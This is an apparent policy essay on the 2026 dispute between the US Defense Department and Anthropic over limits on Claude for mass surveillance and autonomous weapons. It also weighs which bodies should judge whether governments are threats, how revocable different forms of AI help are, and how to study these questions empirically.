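The United States is a democracy by either label, but its government spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic over two possible uses of the company's AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed its national security customers to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

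That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a limit to lawful uses gave Americans too little protection. He also said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

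Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had not raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, complained that officials would have had to call Anthropic in real time to ask for an exception. He also feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth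 barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had not given it a fair hearing. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models. Nobody disputed that the company can't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Lin added that the department could still choose another supplier.

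Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the law required no bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

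On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, since the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Washington designation remains in force, and the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. The outcome now matters little in practice, because 90% of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic by September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

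Neither court decided whether AI surveillance of a whole population should be off limits. The limit Anthropic defended also protects only Americans, so it would not apply if an American agency collected the messages of a journalist in the invented country. Forethought wants Congress to set the rules. The department's policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, which it could cancel at any time, whereas Congress must pass defence and intelligence bills every year and could add limits to them.

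### Five possible judges

Companies know their products and can act quickly, but nobody elected them. Thayer (2026) raises this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may refuse to sell to the government, but argues that it may not supply a critical system and keep control over lawful military uses. The objection is serious when voters can remove the officials in charge, but much weaker when those officials have jailed the opposition. It doesn't apply to a company that refuses to sell.

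Companies also have an interest in the outcome. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Employees may be a partial check on their managers, though they are unelected too. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, and Forethought suggests that AI researchers could each pledge not to work on certain uses.

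Exporting governments can set rules for all their companies at once and punish those that break them. The strongest objection to letting them decide who is a threat is that they favour their allies. Washington approved advanced chips for Saudi and Emirati companies on security conditions that barely addressed how either government treats dissidents. An exporting government may also want the powers it is supposed to deny to others, as Washington's refusal to accept Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance suggests.

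UN bodies can claim to speak for the most countries, but the governments they judge help choose their members. UN members elect the Human Rights Council, and in January some governments that themselves cut off the internet voted against investigating Iran. Independent investigators are less subject to this influence. However, the UN mission on Iran did not publish its finding on the January killings until September, and such missions cannot stop a sale. They are better suited to establishing facts for others to act on.

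Courts have to give reasons, and they can make governments do the same. In the San Francisco case, the government's whole argument for calling Anthropic a risk was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The best objection to relying on courts is that judges defer to officials on national security. Two of the three appeal judges doubted at the hearing that a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A repressive government's own courts may be worse, since the invented country's judges jail journalists. A foreign court can usually act only if someone harmed by a sale finds out about it and sues.

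The people affected bear the harm and often know which office to fear. But many can't speak safely, and outsiders can't easily tell who represents them. A government can set up a friendly association to endorse its cameras, exiles have political ambitions, and a majority may support police surveillance of a minority. Many of those at risk are not citizens of the country concerned, like the Uyghurs in Syria whom a probable Chinese contractor profiled with Claude. A right to demand a review would suit them better than a vote, because a single person with good evidence could use it.

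Decisions can also involve several judges. Suppose there are three, and each wrongly approves 30% of abusive buyers and wrongly refuses 20% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the rule for combining their votes makes a large difference:

| Rule for refusing a sale | Abusive buyers supplied | Harmless buyers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can refuse | 3% | 49% |
| Two of the three must agree | 22% | 10% |
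| All three must agree | 66% | 1% |

A company that wants a contract and a government that wants an ally would tend to make the same mistakes about which buyers to approve, so having both judge a buyer may be little better than having only one do so.

### When a country changes

A correct decision about whether a government is a threat can become wrong as the country changes. Feldstein and Joshi found digital repression rising in some countries that had long scored low. They also describe changes in the other direction, with Hungarian voters removing a powerful incumbent after years of increasingly autocratic rule and young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh forcing their leaders from office. A donor or company therefore needs a way to stop helping a government that becomes repressive and to resume help when a repressive government falls.

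How much a supplier can take back depends on the kind of help:

| Help | What the supplier can stop | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on an online service | All further use, within a day | Code, reports and lists already made |
| A closed model on the government's own computers | New versions and support | A working model |
| An open-weight model | Nothing | The model |
| Chips | Later shipments and some repairs | The machines, until they wear out |
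| Training | Later courses | The skills |
| Money paid in stages | The next payment | Whatever it has already spent |
| A seat in a testing network | Meetings and new results | Methods already learned |

The Pentagon has the second kind of access in this table. Anthropic cannot recall a model that the department already runs, and the model does not get worse with time. The company can only withhold the next version, which matters if the customer wants to keep up with its rivals. The appeals court's majority similarly said the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". But an interior ministry that wants to sort its citizens' messages could be content with an old model for years.

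Users can also need months to replace a service that is easy to switch off. Even Trump's order gave the Defense Department six months to replace Claude, and a hospital may need as long. A contract could therefore end police access immediately while giving clinics time to switch. The supplier would have to separate police and clinic access from the start. Microsoft was able to make this kind of separation when it cut off one Israeli unit and kept serving the rest of the state.

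A contract that lists the events that would end access could also list those that would restore it, such as the release of jailed journalists. An expiry date would also let the supplier leave without accusing the government of anything, because access would end unless both sides renewed it.

The rule for combining votes above can also depend on how reversible the help is. It makes sense to let any one judge block training or access to a model's files, because neither can be taken back. A majority vote would be enough for clinic accounts, which a company can close tomorrow. Letting one judge block those would not be worth refusing half the harmless buyers.

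### Comparing tests and judges

Researchers could compare the three tests by applying them to several hundred old contracts, drawn at random from public procurement registers so that the sample included systems that never caused a scandal. One team would record what was known when each contract was signed: the country's label, the agency's record and the stated use. Another team, without seeing those records, would find out whether officials used the system against peaceful critics in the next five years. The researchers could then count how many abusive buyers would have passed each test and how many harmless ones would have failed it.

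The same sample could show whether dangerous features are as common in democracies as in autocracies. If merged databases appeared in 60% of the systems in autocracies and 30% of those in democracies, detecting the gap with reasonable confidence would take about 40 systems from each group. Only six systems have been studied so far. Many governments publish no useful procurement register, so researchers would need leaks and exiles' testimony to study the most secretive ones.

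An experiment could compare how different groups judge which governments are a threat. Researchers would write case files about real government requests and give them to company reviewers, export officials, UN experts, judges and people from affected communities. Only half of each group would see the country's name. If export officials approved a request from Saudi Arabia but refused the same request from an unnamed monarchy, the difference would measure how much they favour an ally. The experiment would also show whether companies are easier on governments that already pay them.
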